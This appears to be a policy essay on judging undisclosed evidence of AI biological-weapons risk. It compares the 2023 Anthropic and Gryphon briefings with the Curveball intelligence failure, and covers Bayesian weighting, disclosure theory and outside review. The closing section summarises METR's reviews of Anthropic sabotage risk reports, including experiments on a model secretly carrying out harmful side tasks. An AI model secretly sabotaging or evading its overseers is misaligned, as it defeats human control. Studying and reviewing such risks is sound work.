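In October 2002 the intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. They now had "high confidence" that it did, largely because of Curveball.

Policymakers who read the estimate could not tell how much depended on Curveball. The agencies cited multiple sources for the mobile facilities, but the other three had supplied only one report each, and the Pentagon had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator. The Pentagon had not withdrawn that source's report, so analysts started using it again. The agencies also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he was trustworthy.

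At about the same time, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked one of their representatives over lunch for access to Curveball. The division chief recalled the representative saying that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative added that the German service would deny this if asked officially. The chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because the chief assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Neither the chief nor the readers of the estimate knew how much depended on Curveball, and the readers did not know about the doubts either.

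The disagreement peaked on 19 December at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. One of the division's senior officers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant, who considered the analyst the leading expert on the case, wrote a summary the next day that began with the reasons for believing Curveball and played down the division's objections, although it mentioned unresolved questions about his truthfulness.

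The division chief recalled warning McLaughlin in person shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell was due to address the UN Security Council. McLaughlin did not remember the conversation and said he would never have let the information into the speech if he had heard such doubts. The division chief also recalled telling CIA director George Tenet, the night before the speech, that the German reporting had problems. Tenet denied discussing it.

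On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories. He and his staff had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts about Curveball. It concluded that criticism of Curveball softened when people wrote it down and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments.

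Five senior German officials later told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans, and that Curveball had never claimed to have made biological weapons or seen anyone else make them. The officials had an obvious reason to distance themselves from the mistake. According to the commission, their service had officially stood by the reporting before the war and had allowed the Americans to use it publicly.

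Investigators in Iraq found no mobile weapons programme. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that CIA analysts who had urged the agency to admit its mistake lost their jobs.

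### The 2023 briefings compared

| | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Curveball, 2000–04 | AI briefings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence? | The researchers, the journals and the US government | A foreign intelligence service, which gave US agencies summaries | Anthropic and Gryphon, which briefed some officials |
| Did anyone independent read it? | Yes, the advisory board and most of the WHO group | Nobody independent questioned him before the war | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
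| Did dissent reach the decision-maker? | Yes, with votes and reasons | No, the doubts did not reach Powell | Partly, and some of it after the executive order |
| Could anyone test the claim later? | The experiments, yes; the risk of misuse, hardly | Yes, after the invasion | Only in part |

Private companies held the evidence in 2023, which is the most important difference from the earlier cases. NIH had paid for the bird flu research, the researchers wanted to publish it, and the government could ask its own advisory board to read the papers. After the Iraq war, the president's commission had unrestricted access to every document the intelligence agencies had used. A similar inquiry into the 2023 warnings could read any notes officials kept, but it would need consent from Anthropic and Gryphon, or a legal power, to obtain the test questions, transcripts and scores they held.

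Anthropic also chose which findings to present, and it was asking for policies that would affect its own industry. Those are good reasons for others to examine the evidence, but they do not suggest that the company distorted anything. Curveball lied, and the CIA suspected he did it to gain asylum. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or Gryphon invented a result, so his case is weak evidence about whether their findings were true.

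The Curveball case is more useful for showing how qualifications get lost. Some of Anthropic's were missing from Amodei's spoken testimony, and Casagrande's clearest one came only after the executive order. Senators were still much better informed than Powell. They had the condition about guardrails in writing, and a day after the hearing Anthropic published its judgment that the present effect was probably small. The worst doubts about Curveball were in internal CIA messages and conversations.

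The advisory board's report gave the minority's reasons alongside the majority's, so the health secretary could read both before making a decision. Anthropic and Gryphon neither published a dissenting view from the experts who tested Claude nor said that there was none, so nobody outside the two firms knows whether any of those experts disagreed with the conclusions.

In both cases readers could also mistake one source for several. The intelligence agencies attributed their finding about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, though nearly all the reports came from Curveball. The policy paper that 1a3orn criticised counted Anthropic's study twice.

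Independent readers can sometimes find a serious error quickly. The commission described how American agencies failed to examine documents about a supposed sale of uranium to Iraq, although they could have done so from October 2002. When the United States gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, its experts immediately saw that they were forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. But careful readers can also disagree about how dangerous the same evidence is, as the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper shows.

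Curveball described vehicles and buildings that investigators could look for, and they found that he was wrong. Amodei, by contrast, mainly forecast what future models might do, and later studies could only partly test those forecasts.

The 2023 findings would, however, be easier to check in one respect than either of the earlier cases. If Anthropic and Gryphon kept the questions and the old versions of the models, an outside expert could ask the same models the same questions today and grade the answers afresh. Nobody could repeat Curveball's years in Iraq, and repeating the bird flu experiments would have meant remaking the viruses.

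## How much should an official believe without seeing the evidence?

Officials who heard the 2023 warnings could not rerun Gryphon's questions, so they had to decide how much to trust the people warning them. On reasonable assumptions, a company's word alone should raise an official's estimate of the danger only modestly. An independent expert who has read the data can raise it much further, but people who have only heard the company's summary add very little. Even a modest estimate can justify cheap, reversible measures.

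### What a warning is worth

A warning is evidence only to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. If a company would issue the same warning either way, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's mind. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls this kind of news neutral because it leaves every possible starting belief unchanged.

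The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates about Anthropic. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. A company would have an 80 per cent chance of warning about the danger if it is real and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the company warns in 80 of them. The danger is not real in the other 900, and the company warns in 360 of those. Only 80 of the 440 warnings are correct, so after a warning the official should put the chance that the danger is real at about 18 per cent.

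A quicker way to do the sum is to multiply the official's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. The starting odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 per cent.

Suppose an independent expert reads the company's data and endorses the warning. If the expert would endorse a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1, the ratio is 8. An expert who had seen only the company's summary would be much worse at telling the two apart, so that endorsement might have a ratio of 1.2.

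| What the official learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| The company warns | 2 | 18% |
| The company warns, and an expert who saw only its summary agrees | 2 × 1.2 | 21% |
| The company warns, and an expert who read the data agrees | 2 × 8 | 64% |
| The company warns, but an expert who read the data does not endorse the warning | 2 × 0.22 | 5% |

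In the last case the official ends up less worried than before the company spoke. The expert's reading is valuable because it could have raised or lowered the official's worry. The table also assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent of the company's. An expert who shares the company's assumptions about what attackers find difficult would warrant a ratio below 8.

A false warning can be an honest mistake, and the 0.4 in the example includes such mistakes. For instance, a specialist who is impressed by a chatbot's accurate answers may overestimate how much those answers would help a beginner.

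An official also has to assign a probability to each claim separately. In 2023 it was reasonable to be almost certain that Claude sometimes gave experts accurate answers, because Anthropic and its contractor had both seen it happen and neither had much reason to invent it. It was reasonable to give a much lower probability to the forecast that models might supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years.

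### What the two firms stood to gain or lose

Anthropic was describing a hazard in its own product, which could have put off customers and invited regulation. Amodei also accepted that the tests he wanted might slow the whole industry, including his own company.

But the warning could have helped Anthropic too. Large developers can usually afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones, and limits on open release would mainly have affected competitors who gave their models away. In his written testimony, Amodei asked for stringent cybersecurity standards and said Anthropic was already moving to adopt the practices it had recommended to the government. A rule requiring those practices would therefore have cost Anthropic less than it cost a rival that had not started.

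He also argued that the best remedies for powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so working at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong position to develop safety techniques and warn about risks. Anyone he persuaded of the danger therefore had a reason to want Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's investment in his company, though not in connection with biology. Amodei agreed that press reports of $300 million for at least a tenth of the company sounded broadly correct (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who also testified, told the senators that many academics have no commercial ties and have reputations to protect. He thought this made them "a very good yardstick", though not a perfect one.

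Gryphon also had a business interest, since more official concern could have meant more work for the firm. In October 2023 its chief scientific officer, Margaret Rush, gave a short talk at an event held by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Her slides, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), described the firm as a recognised expert in the threats and vulnerabilities of language models. Casagrande's call for larger experiments fitted that business interest, but his admission that the firm's tests had not settled the main question did not.

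The harm a company risks by issuing a warning makes the warning more credible only if a false warning would harm the company more than a true one. The main extra harm from a false warning comes from the chance of being found out. If all warnings harm the company equally, it will warn less often whether or not the danger is real. Its probability of warning might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if the danger is real and from 0.4 to 0.2 if it is not, but a warning would still be twice as likely when the danger is real.

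Amodei took some risk of being caught in a mistake when he testified under oath, offered senators private briefings and asked for outsiders to test his company's models. Secrecy reduced that risk, since very few people could catch one. An official therefore had more reason to trust Anthropic's admissions, such as its statement that the models' help was incomplete and unreliable, than its timetable.

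### When agreement adds little

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. They had all heard about the same study from the company that ran it, so their shared reaction is not independent confirmation. Most people would also find a briefing about biological weapons disquieting even if its conclusions were wrong.

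Suppose that ten people heard the briefing and that each one's concern has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An official who treated them as ten separate pieces of evidence would multiply the ten ratios together to get about 6.2, which would raise the estimate in the earlier example from 18 to 58 per cent. If all ten were reacting to the same summary, the estimate should rise only to about 21 per cent.

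Philosophers disagree about how general this problem is. *Testimonial Norms* summarises Alvin Goldman's argument that agreement among experts does not always strengthen a case, because their judgments may depend on the same information. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is "not in general true". One reason to agree with Coady is that a person who adopts someone else's opinion may have chosen carefully whom to believe. An official who had dismissed several earlier scares but took this one seriously would add some evidence. Amodei did not say who the officials were, so the senators could not tell whether any fitted that description.

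Something similar happened in the second round of questions at the hearing itself. Blumenthal credited all three witnesses with describing AI's biological effects, but only Amodei had reported any tests in his opening statement. When Amodei repeated his forecast of two to three years, Bengio said he completely agreed about the timeline. He then cited his own written estimate of a few years to a couple of decades, and went on to discuss AI systems that escape human control. A senator could easily have taken this as a second expert's confirmation of the biological forecast. Intelligence analysts had made a worse mistake with Curveball, whose reports they presented as the work of several sources.

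### What the box of test tubes proved

Casagrande's black box is the most memorable evidence from 2023, but it shows almost nothing about uplift. Esvelt is a genetic engineer who could almost certainly have chosen and bought the same pieces of DNA without ChatGPT, so the box could have had the same contents even if chatbots were useless to attackers.

The box lacks what intelligence analysts call "diagnosticity," meaning how much a piece of evidence helps them choose between rival explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a guide published by the CIA, includes a method for judging it. Analysts list the explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then judge the diagnosticity of each item. An item that fits all the explanations equally well has none, however alarming it is.

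The box showed that a knowledgeable person could obtain the ingredients and that a chatbot would discuss the project with him, but not that a novice could have done anything with the tubes or that anyone needed a chatbot to fill them. The contents were dangerous only "if assembled correctly", as Bloomberg Law put it, and assembling them takes a great deal of skilled laboratory work, the kind that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at.

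Gryphon's comparison of older and newer models was much less dramatic but was better evidence of progress, because its result would probably have been different if progress had stalled.

The box was better evidence about the companies that sell DNA than about chatbots. It gave officials at the meeting good reason to want stricter checks on DNA orders, but not to believe that chatbots had made amateurs dangerous.

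### How to interpret silence

When people withhold information, others usually suspect that it would hurt their case. Milgrom modelled this with a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

A hypothetical company wants officials to believe its model is dangerous. The model's accuracy on a set of test questions could be 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, all equally likely. If the company says nothing, officials guess the average, 50 per cent, so a company with a score of 60 or 80 will publish it. Officials then realise that a silent company must have scored 20 or 40, and lower their guess to 30. A company with a score of 40 will now publish too, so officials can conclude that a company that stays silent scored 20.

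This reasoning holds only if publishing has no downside and officials can tell when something is missing. Anthropic openly said it was withholding details, so officials knew the evidence was incomplete, but publishing some of those details could have been dangerous.

Later economists studied what happens when silence may have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold facts whose release would not harm their firms' earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a version in which the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove its absence, so a sender with bad news can pretend to have no evidence. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, showed that this is a special case of a broader theory in which the sender knows how much disclosure would cost but the audience does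 not.

An information hazard fits that theory well, because a company knows what is in its transcripts and outsiders do not. Suppose that in half of all cases publishing the score would be too dangerous, whatever the score is. Some silent companies will then have high scores, so a company with a score of 20 or 40 can stay silent without revealing that its score is low. Officials should interpret silence as an average score of about 43 per cent rather than 20. If publishing would be too dangerous in only one case in ten, the average is about 29 per cent.

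An official should be more suspicious of a missing item when the reason for withholding it is less believable. The reason is very believable for Gryphon's questions and the models' best answers, so their absence means little. It is much weaker for the overall accuracy rate, which companies should normally publish according to the developers' own later guidelines. An official could reasonably have suspected that the missing figure was less impressive than Casagrande's phrase "almost all questions accurately at least sometimes".

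Anthropic's silence about its score could mean that the score was very high or that it was low. Either could have embarrassed the company, and a high score may be more dangerous to publish. If a score of 80 were too dangerous to release but a score of 60 were not, a company with 60 would publish, while companies with very high or low scores would stay silent. Anthropic's judgment that the present effect was probably small makes a very high score less likely but does not rule it out.

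Legal risk is another innocent reason, besides danger, to withhold findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or who publish the results, could unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. It says this applies especially to experiments that compare people working with and without a model. Researchers therefore often test similar but harmless procedures.

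Time limits also affect what officials hear. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that the facts left out are no more favourable than the least favourable one presented. Anyone listening to a short opening statement can make the same assumption.

People are often not sceptical enough when information is withheld from them. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were too trusting about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Officials get almost no feedback on warnings about biological weapons, because attacks are rare.

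According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a sender may be able to hide more from a policymaker who is choosing among a few fixed options, because slightly better evidence may not change the choice. For example, if a senator can only vote for or against a bill, a company has little reason to reveal more once it has secured the senator's vote. But the company has a reason to keep publishing if an agency increases funding or safeguards gradually as the evidence improves.

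### What intelligence analysts have to disclose

American intelligence agencies regularly brief policymakers who cannot see the underlying evidence. The National Intelligence University cites the October 2002 estimate on Iraq as one that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well the agencies' reports express uncertainty. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman recount in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the reforms also included written standards for analysts and an ombudsman to monitor the quality of their work.

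The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the current standards for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including their access, motives and possible bias, and are strongly encouraged to explain which sources matter most to their main judgments. They must separate information from assumptions and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They must also tell policymakers about significant disagreements.

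The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and analysts must express it in terms with fixed ranges, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence describes how good the evidence for that estimate is. To avoid confusion, analysts may not state both in the same sentence.

Amodei's "substantial risk" is not on the directive's scale, and one senator could have taken it to mean 10 per cent while another took it to mean 70. His forecast also depended on skill in biology continuing to grow with computing power. He said that he was extrapolating, but did not say what evidence would have changed his mind.

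A statement that followed the directive might have read: "Models without safeguards are unlikely to supply all the missing knowledge by mid-2026. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one company's tests and nobody has adequately compared the model with a search engine." The word "unlikely" is only an illustration. Nothing in the statement would help an attacker, and an official would learn much more from it than from "substantial risk".

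The directive also forbids analysts from shaping their assessments to support a policy. Amodei presented his findings and his policy requests together, as witnesses before Congress usually do. An official could have asked an intelligence agency to assess the findings separately, if Anthropic and Gryphon had let its analysts read the material.

### Questions for a briefing

A company can answer many useful questions without revealing anything hazardous. These questions are the best test of its openness because it cannot cite an information hazard to avoid answering them. If it still refuses, the official can again suspect that the answers would weaken its case.

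The table lists nine such questions, with the public answers for the 2023 warnings. Most of the details about the tests come from Casagrande's December statement.

| Question | Public answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| What are you claiming about today's models, and what about future ones? | Anthropic thought the present effect was probably small. Amodei saw a substantial risk in two to three years but gave no probability. |
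| How many questions did you ask, how many times, and how often was the model right? | Several dozen questions, at least ten times each. The models got almost all of them right at least sometimes. The firms gave no rates. |
| Who marked the answers, and did a second expert check them? | Neither firm said. |
| Which safeguards were running? | Anthropic's experts used a version without its usual monitoring and enforcement tools. |
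| How did people without the model do on the same task? | RAND had run one small experiment, with mixed results. There had been no sufficiently large comparison. |
| Did older models do worse, and by how much? | They did significantly worse. Casagrande did not say by how much. |
| Did any of your experts disagree, and has anyone independent read the transcripts? | Neither firm reported any disagreement or any independent reader. |
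| What do you stand to gain or lose from the policies you want? | Amodei acknowledged Google's investment when Hawley asked. Neither firm set out its interests in full. |
| What result would change your mind? | Casagrande said larger experiments would settle whether models helped more than conventional tools. Amodei named no such result. |

The question about people without the model matters most. Casagrande's answer should have made an official less confident in the warning, but it didn't suggest that the warning was false.

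Anthropic later showed that it could safely reveal whether its expert red-teamers disagreed, without readers needing to see a transcript. In March 2025 it reported that they had reached mixed conclusions about its latest model, and that some had seen improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of making weapons.

### Acting on a modest probability

An official does not have to believe a danger is likely before acting on it. Suppose a biological disaster would cause 100 units of harm, and a measure would prevent a tenth of that harm if the danger is real. The measure is then worth 10 units multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. With the earlier probabilities, it is worth 1 unit before the company's warning, 1.8 after it, and 6.4 once an independent expert has read the data and agreed.

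A measure that costs 1.5 units is worthwhile once the company warns. One that costs 5 units is worthwhile only after the expert's endorsement. An expert who had read only the summary would raise the value to about 2.1, which would not change either decision.

It also matters whether the government can undo the measure, because at 18 per cent the alarm is more than four times as likely to be false as true. If it is false and the government can end the measure next year, the measure will have been an unnecessary burden for one year. A permanent rule would remain a burden long after the mistake came to light.

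The best candidates for action in 2023 were therefore cheap measures that produced information or had other benefits. Amodei told Blumenthal that without a way to measure the risks, regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Even an official who doubted Amodei's forecast would have had good reason to fund the missing experiments.

Checks on DNA orders are also useful against skilled attackers who do not need a chatbot. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes screening as uneven across the industry and recommends a standardised system. Uneven screening would be a problem even if Anthropic had been wrong about Claude.

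Developers can take their own precautions on weak evidence because they can quickly remove a filter that proves unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (October 2025) described the evidence on biological risk as limited and contested, but noted that developers had added safeguards to their most capable models anyway.

The more restrictive proposals needed better evidence. At the hearing, Blumenthal and Bengio favoured licences for developers, and Amodei wanted the law to require every new model to pass safety tests before release. If these rules slowed AI substantially, they could delay the benefits Amodei listed, including better treatments for cancer and cheaper energy. Congress could have limited the harm from a mistake by giving strict rules an expiry date.

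Officials also had time to find out more. Amodei placed the serious danger two to three years away, and Gryphon's question set was small enough that a vetted specialist could probably have read a good sample of the answers within weeks.

Open release is an important exception. It cannot be undone, so a modest probability of serious harm may justify a short, reversible delay while someone checks the evidence. The same probability is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban.

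### When the stakes overwhelm the evidence

This way of deciding lets anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe justify almost any policy. If the disaster would cause a million units of harm instead of 100, the same measure is worth 10,000 units before anyone has given a warning, and 100 units even if the chance of danger is only one in a thousand. The company's warning and the expert's opinion then hardly matter.

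The problem is worse when nobody can check the claim, because a bigger disaster is as easy to describe as a smaller one. An official should therefore be more sceptical of an unverified claim the bigger the disaster it describes. The stakes on the other side are also enormous. Amodei wrote that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand AI's power to adversaries who did not share its values. Opponents of strict rules can use that possibility in the same way, so multiplying a guess by a huge number does not show which side is right.

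Anthropic later argued that biological risk deserved priority because of its "high consequences and increasing plausibility". This argument is better than one based on consequences alone, because by then the company could cite its own experiments as evidence that the danger had become more plausible.

Politicians may use limited evidence to support very large proposals. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the cases of sensitive research that Anthropic reported in September 2026 and quoted Representative Greg Casar, who objected that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Casar was also pushing for a ban on "superintelligent" AI. Anthropic's report supports his complaint about voluntary safeguards much better than it supports a ban.

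An unlikely disaster can still justify action. People sensibly insure their houses against fire, even though the chance of one is far below 18 per cent. But insurers can estimate the risk of fire from a long record of past fires, whereas officials in 2023 had to rely mainly on the judgment of the people asking them to act.

High stakes also make checking more valuable. In the original example, an independent reading was worth something because it could change the decision about a measure costing 5 units. It is worth far more when a mistaken decision could lose thousands of units in either direction. An official who feared that Amodei was right therefore had the strongest reason to insist that someone independent read Gryphon's transcripts.

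## Who could examine the evidence on the public's behalf?

No independent expert is publicly known to have read the 2023 transcripts and reported a judgment on them. Specialist evaluators and government scientists are best placed to do this work in biology, but they usually need the company's consent. A security clearance doesn't replace that consent, because a company's findings are generally not classified. Anthropic has since let an outside group, METR, read unredacted reports on other dangers and publish its disagreements, so this kind of review can work. But Anthropic's policy does not automatically require an outside review when a model crosses a biological threshold.

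### The proposals of 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic called for impartial third parties to run national security evaluations. It also said it was setting up a process for laboratories to report national security risks, and ways to reduce them, to others who needed to know. It did not say who would pay the third parties, who would appoint their staff, or whether they could publicly disagree with a developer.

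Two other proposals from that year have different strengths. The Johns Hopkins centre's forum for sharing sensitive results would be a good way to spread a warning among people who already take it seriously, but 1a3orn's paid opponents would be more likely to look for mistakes in the warning.

An independent reviewer of the 2023 tests would have needed Gryphon's questions, the models' answers and the scores, because a company's summary can leave out their flaws. The reviewer would also have needed to know enough virology to recognise a bad answer, and enough about testing to ask what a search engine would have produced. Finally, the reviewer would have needed an income that didn't depend on the verdict and the freedom to say in public that Anthropic was wrong.

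### Legislators

In the private briefing that Amodei offered, senators would have seen only what Anthropic chose to show them. If Gryphon asked 40 questions ten times each, there were 400 answers to read, and few senators or aides could have told a correct answer about virology from an invented one.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the course of legislative business, so they are unusually free to report what they learn. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. A company that considers its transcripts dangerous therefore has a reason to show members very little.

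Congressional committees can subpoena documents, which would have been the most direct way to get Gryphon's transcripts. Voluntary requests are less reliable. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about security incidents during Anthropic's tests of its models, and the company replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. These are basic facts about the review's scope, and disclosing them would not help anyone carry out an attack.

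### What a security clearance opens

A 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, required by Biden's executive order, considered who should test AI models for chemical and biological dangers and raised the possibility of background checks or security clearances for evaluators. Such vetting gives a company some assurance that people who see its findings won't leak them, but it does not entitle anyone to see them.

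Executive Order 13526 (2009), which governs most classified information, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it. When a company pays for tests of its own model, the results normally meet none of these conditions. They are confidential business information, and the company decides who sees them, so even a virologist with the highest security clearance has no special right to read them.

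Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the government restrict information about their design from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Congress has passed no equivalent law for biology.

The government could control the evidence by running the tests itself or commissioning them. It could then classify the results, since the order covers weapons of mass destruction. Cleared experts could read the results but would risk prosecution if they leaked them. The public might learn even less, though, because Anthropic can publish its own test results whenever it likes, whereas an expert who has read classified results needs the government's permission to discuss them. The order forbids officials to classify something merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but people who can't see the material will rarely be able to tell when an official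 has broken that rule.

The bird flu board could read the two papers in full because they were unclassified, but it got only a briefing on the classified intelligence.

### Government scientists

If government scientists can test a model themselves, they don't have to rely on the company's transcripts. The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In August 2024 the American institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before release. That November the two institutes published a joint report on their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests of its biological abilities. New tests are more useful than a second reading of the company's test results because they are less likely to repeat the company's mistakes.

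In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum calling for classified evaluations of whether AI models could create or worsen chemical and biological threats. It gave the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the American institute 210 days to prepare a roadmap, and gave the Department of Energy 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests. Both deadlines fell in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

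By then, the staff cuts that the Philadelphia Inquirer reported had depleted the government's expertise in biological defence, and the White House lost biosecurity staff too. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its remit still included biosecurity, but it depended on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI briefed federal agencies in 2026, as Anthropic had in 2023. Such briefings are a poor substitute for specialists on the government's own staff, because someone at the briefing has to know which claims to doubt.

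On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the review of advanced models. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), developers may give agencies 30 days to examine a model before its public release. The review is voluntary and classified, and it focuses on cyberattacks and excludes biology. A company that wanted the government to check a claim about biological weapons would have to arrange that separately.

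The government has more power over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests. The 5 July issue of mattsbiodefense reported that the government had switched off Anthropic's best model, Fable, about three weeks earlier and had since allowed it back, and that it was keeping OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under controlled release. But the government's power to stop a model doesn't help the public judge whether the evidence against it was sound.

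The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has continued to test safeguards against biological misuse. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the company's August report that the institute was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the institute is skilled and has useful access. A jailbreak shows that a filter can fail, but someone still has to judge how much the resulting answers would help an attacker.

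### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets out how the company will let outsiders examine its claims. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It may redact passages to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to briefly explain why it was made.

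Outside reviewers get a much fuller version than the public does. Anthropic may withhold information from them only to comply with a legal prohibition or protect its legal rights, and it says it would not withhold information merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers of a biological chapter should therefore see the hazardous passages that the public can't.

However, a Risk Report is a summary, and the policy does not guarantee access to the underlying transcripts. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions. If similar terms had applied in 2023, a reviewer could have read the full account of Gryphon's tests but might not have seen any of Claude's answers.

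The rules on independence are fairly strict. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, must approve them. The policy also advises against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" would allow a group that earned most of its money from AI developers.

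Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic asks them to comment on the redactions as well as the reasoning, and to say whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement. Readers can then tell whether the disagreement is about something they cannot see.

Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to its board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

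The main weakness is that Anthropic does not commit to a review when a model crosses a biological threshold, however much of the biology chapter it redacts. It commits to one if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions. Yet Anthropic has the best reasons to redact material on biology, so that is where the public most needs someone else to read the full version.

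The Trust can request a review of any Risk Report, or of a single section. It gained this power in April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The review may be private, in which case the public might never learn what the reviewer thought.

Anthropic can also change the terms, and it revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointed out that the safety goals in an accompanying roadmap were not "hard commitments" either. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic asked governments to require developers to engage external evaluators, so individual companies would no longer decide whether to do so.

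### METR's reading of an unredacted report

METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do on their own, assessed an early Anthropic report on sabotage in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. Reviewers of undisclosed findings on biological risk would have a similar job, which is to read what the public cannot and say whether the company's conclusion is sound.

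The fullest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought this was right for most of the material, but that one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without much improving public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted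 material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

More importantly, Anthropic privately told METR that one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reader of the public report would have missed both points. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report, so an outside check limited to the redactions can miss important omissions.

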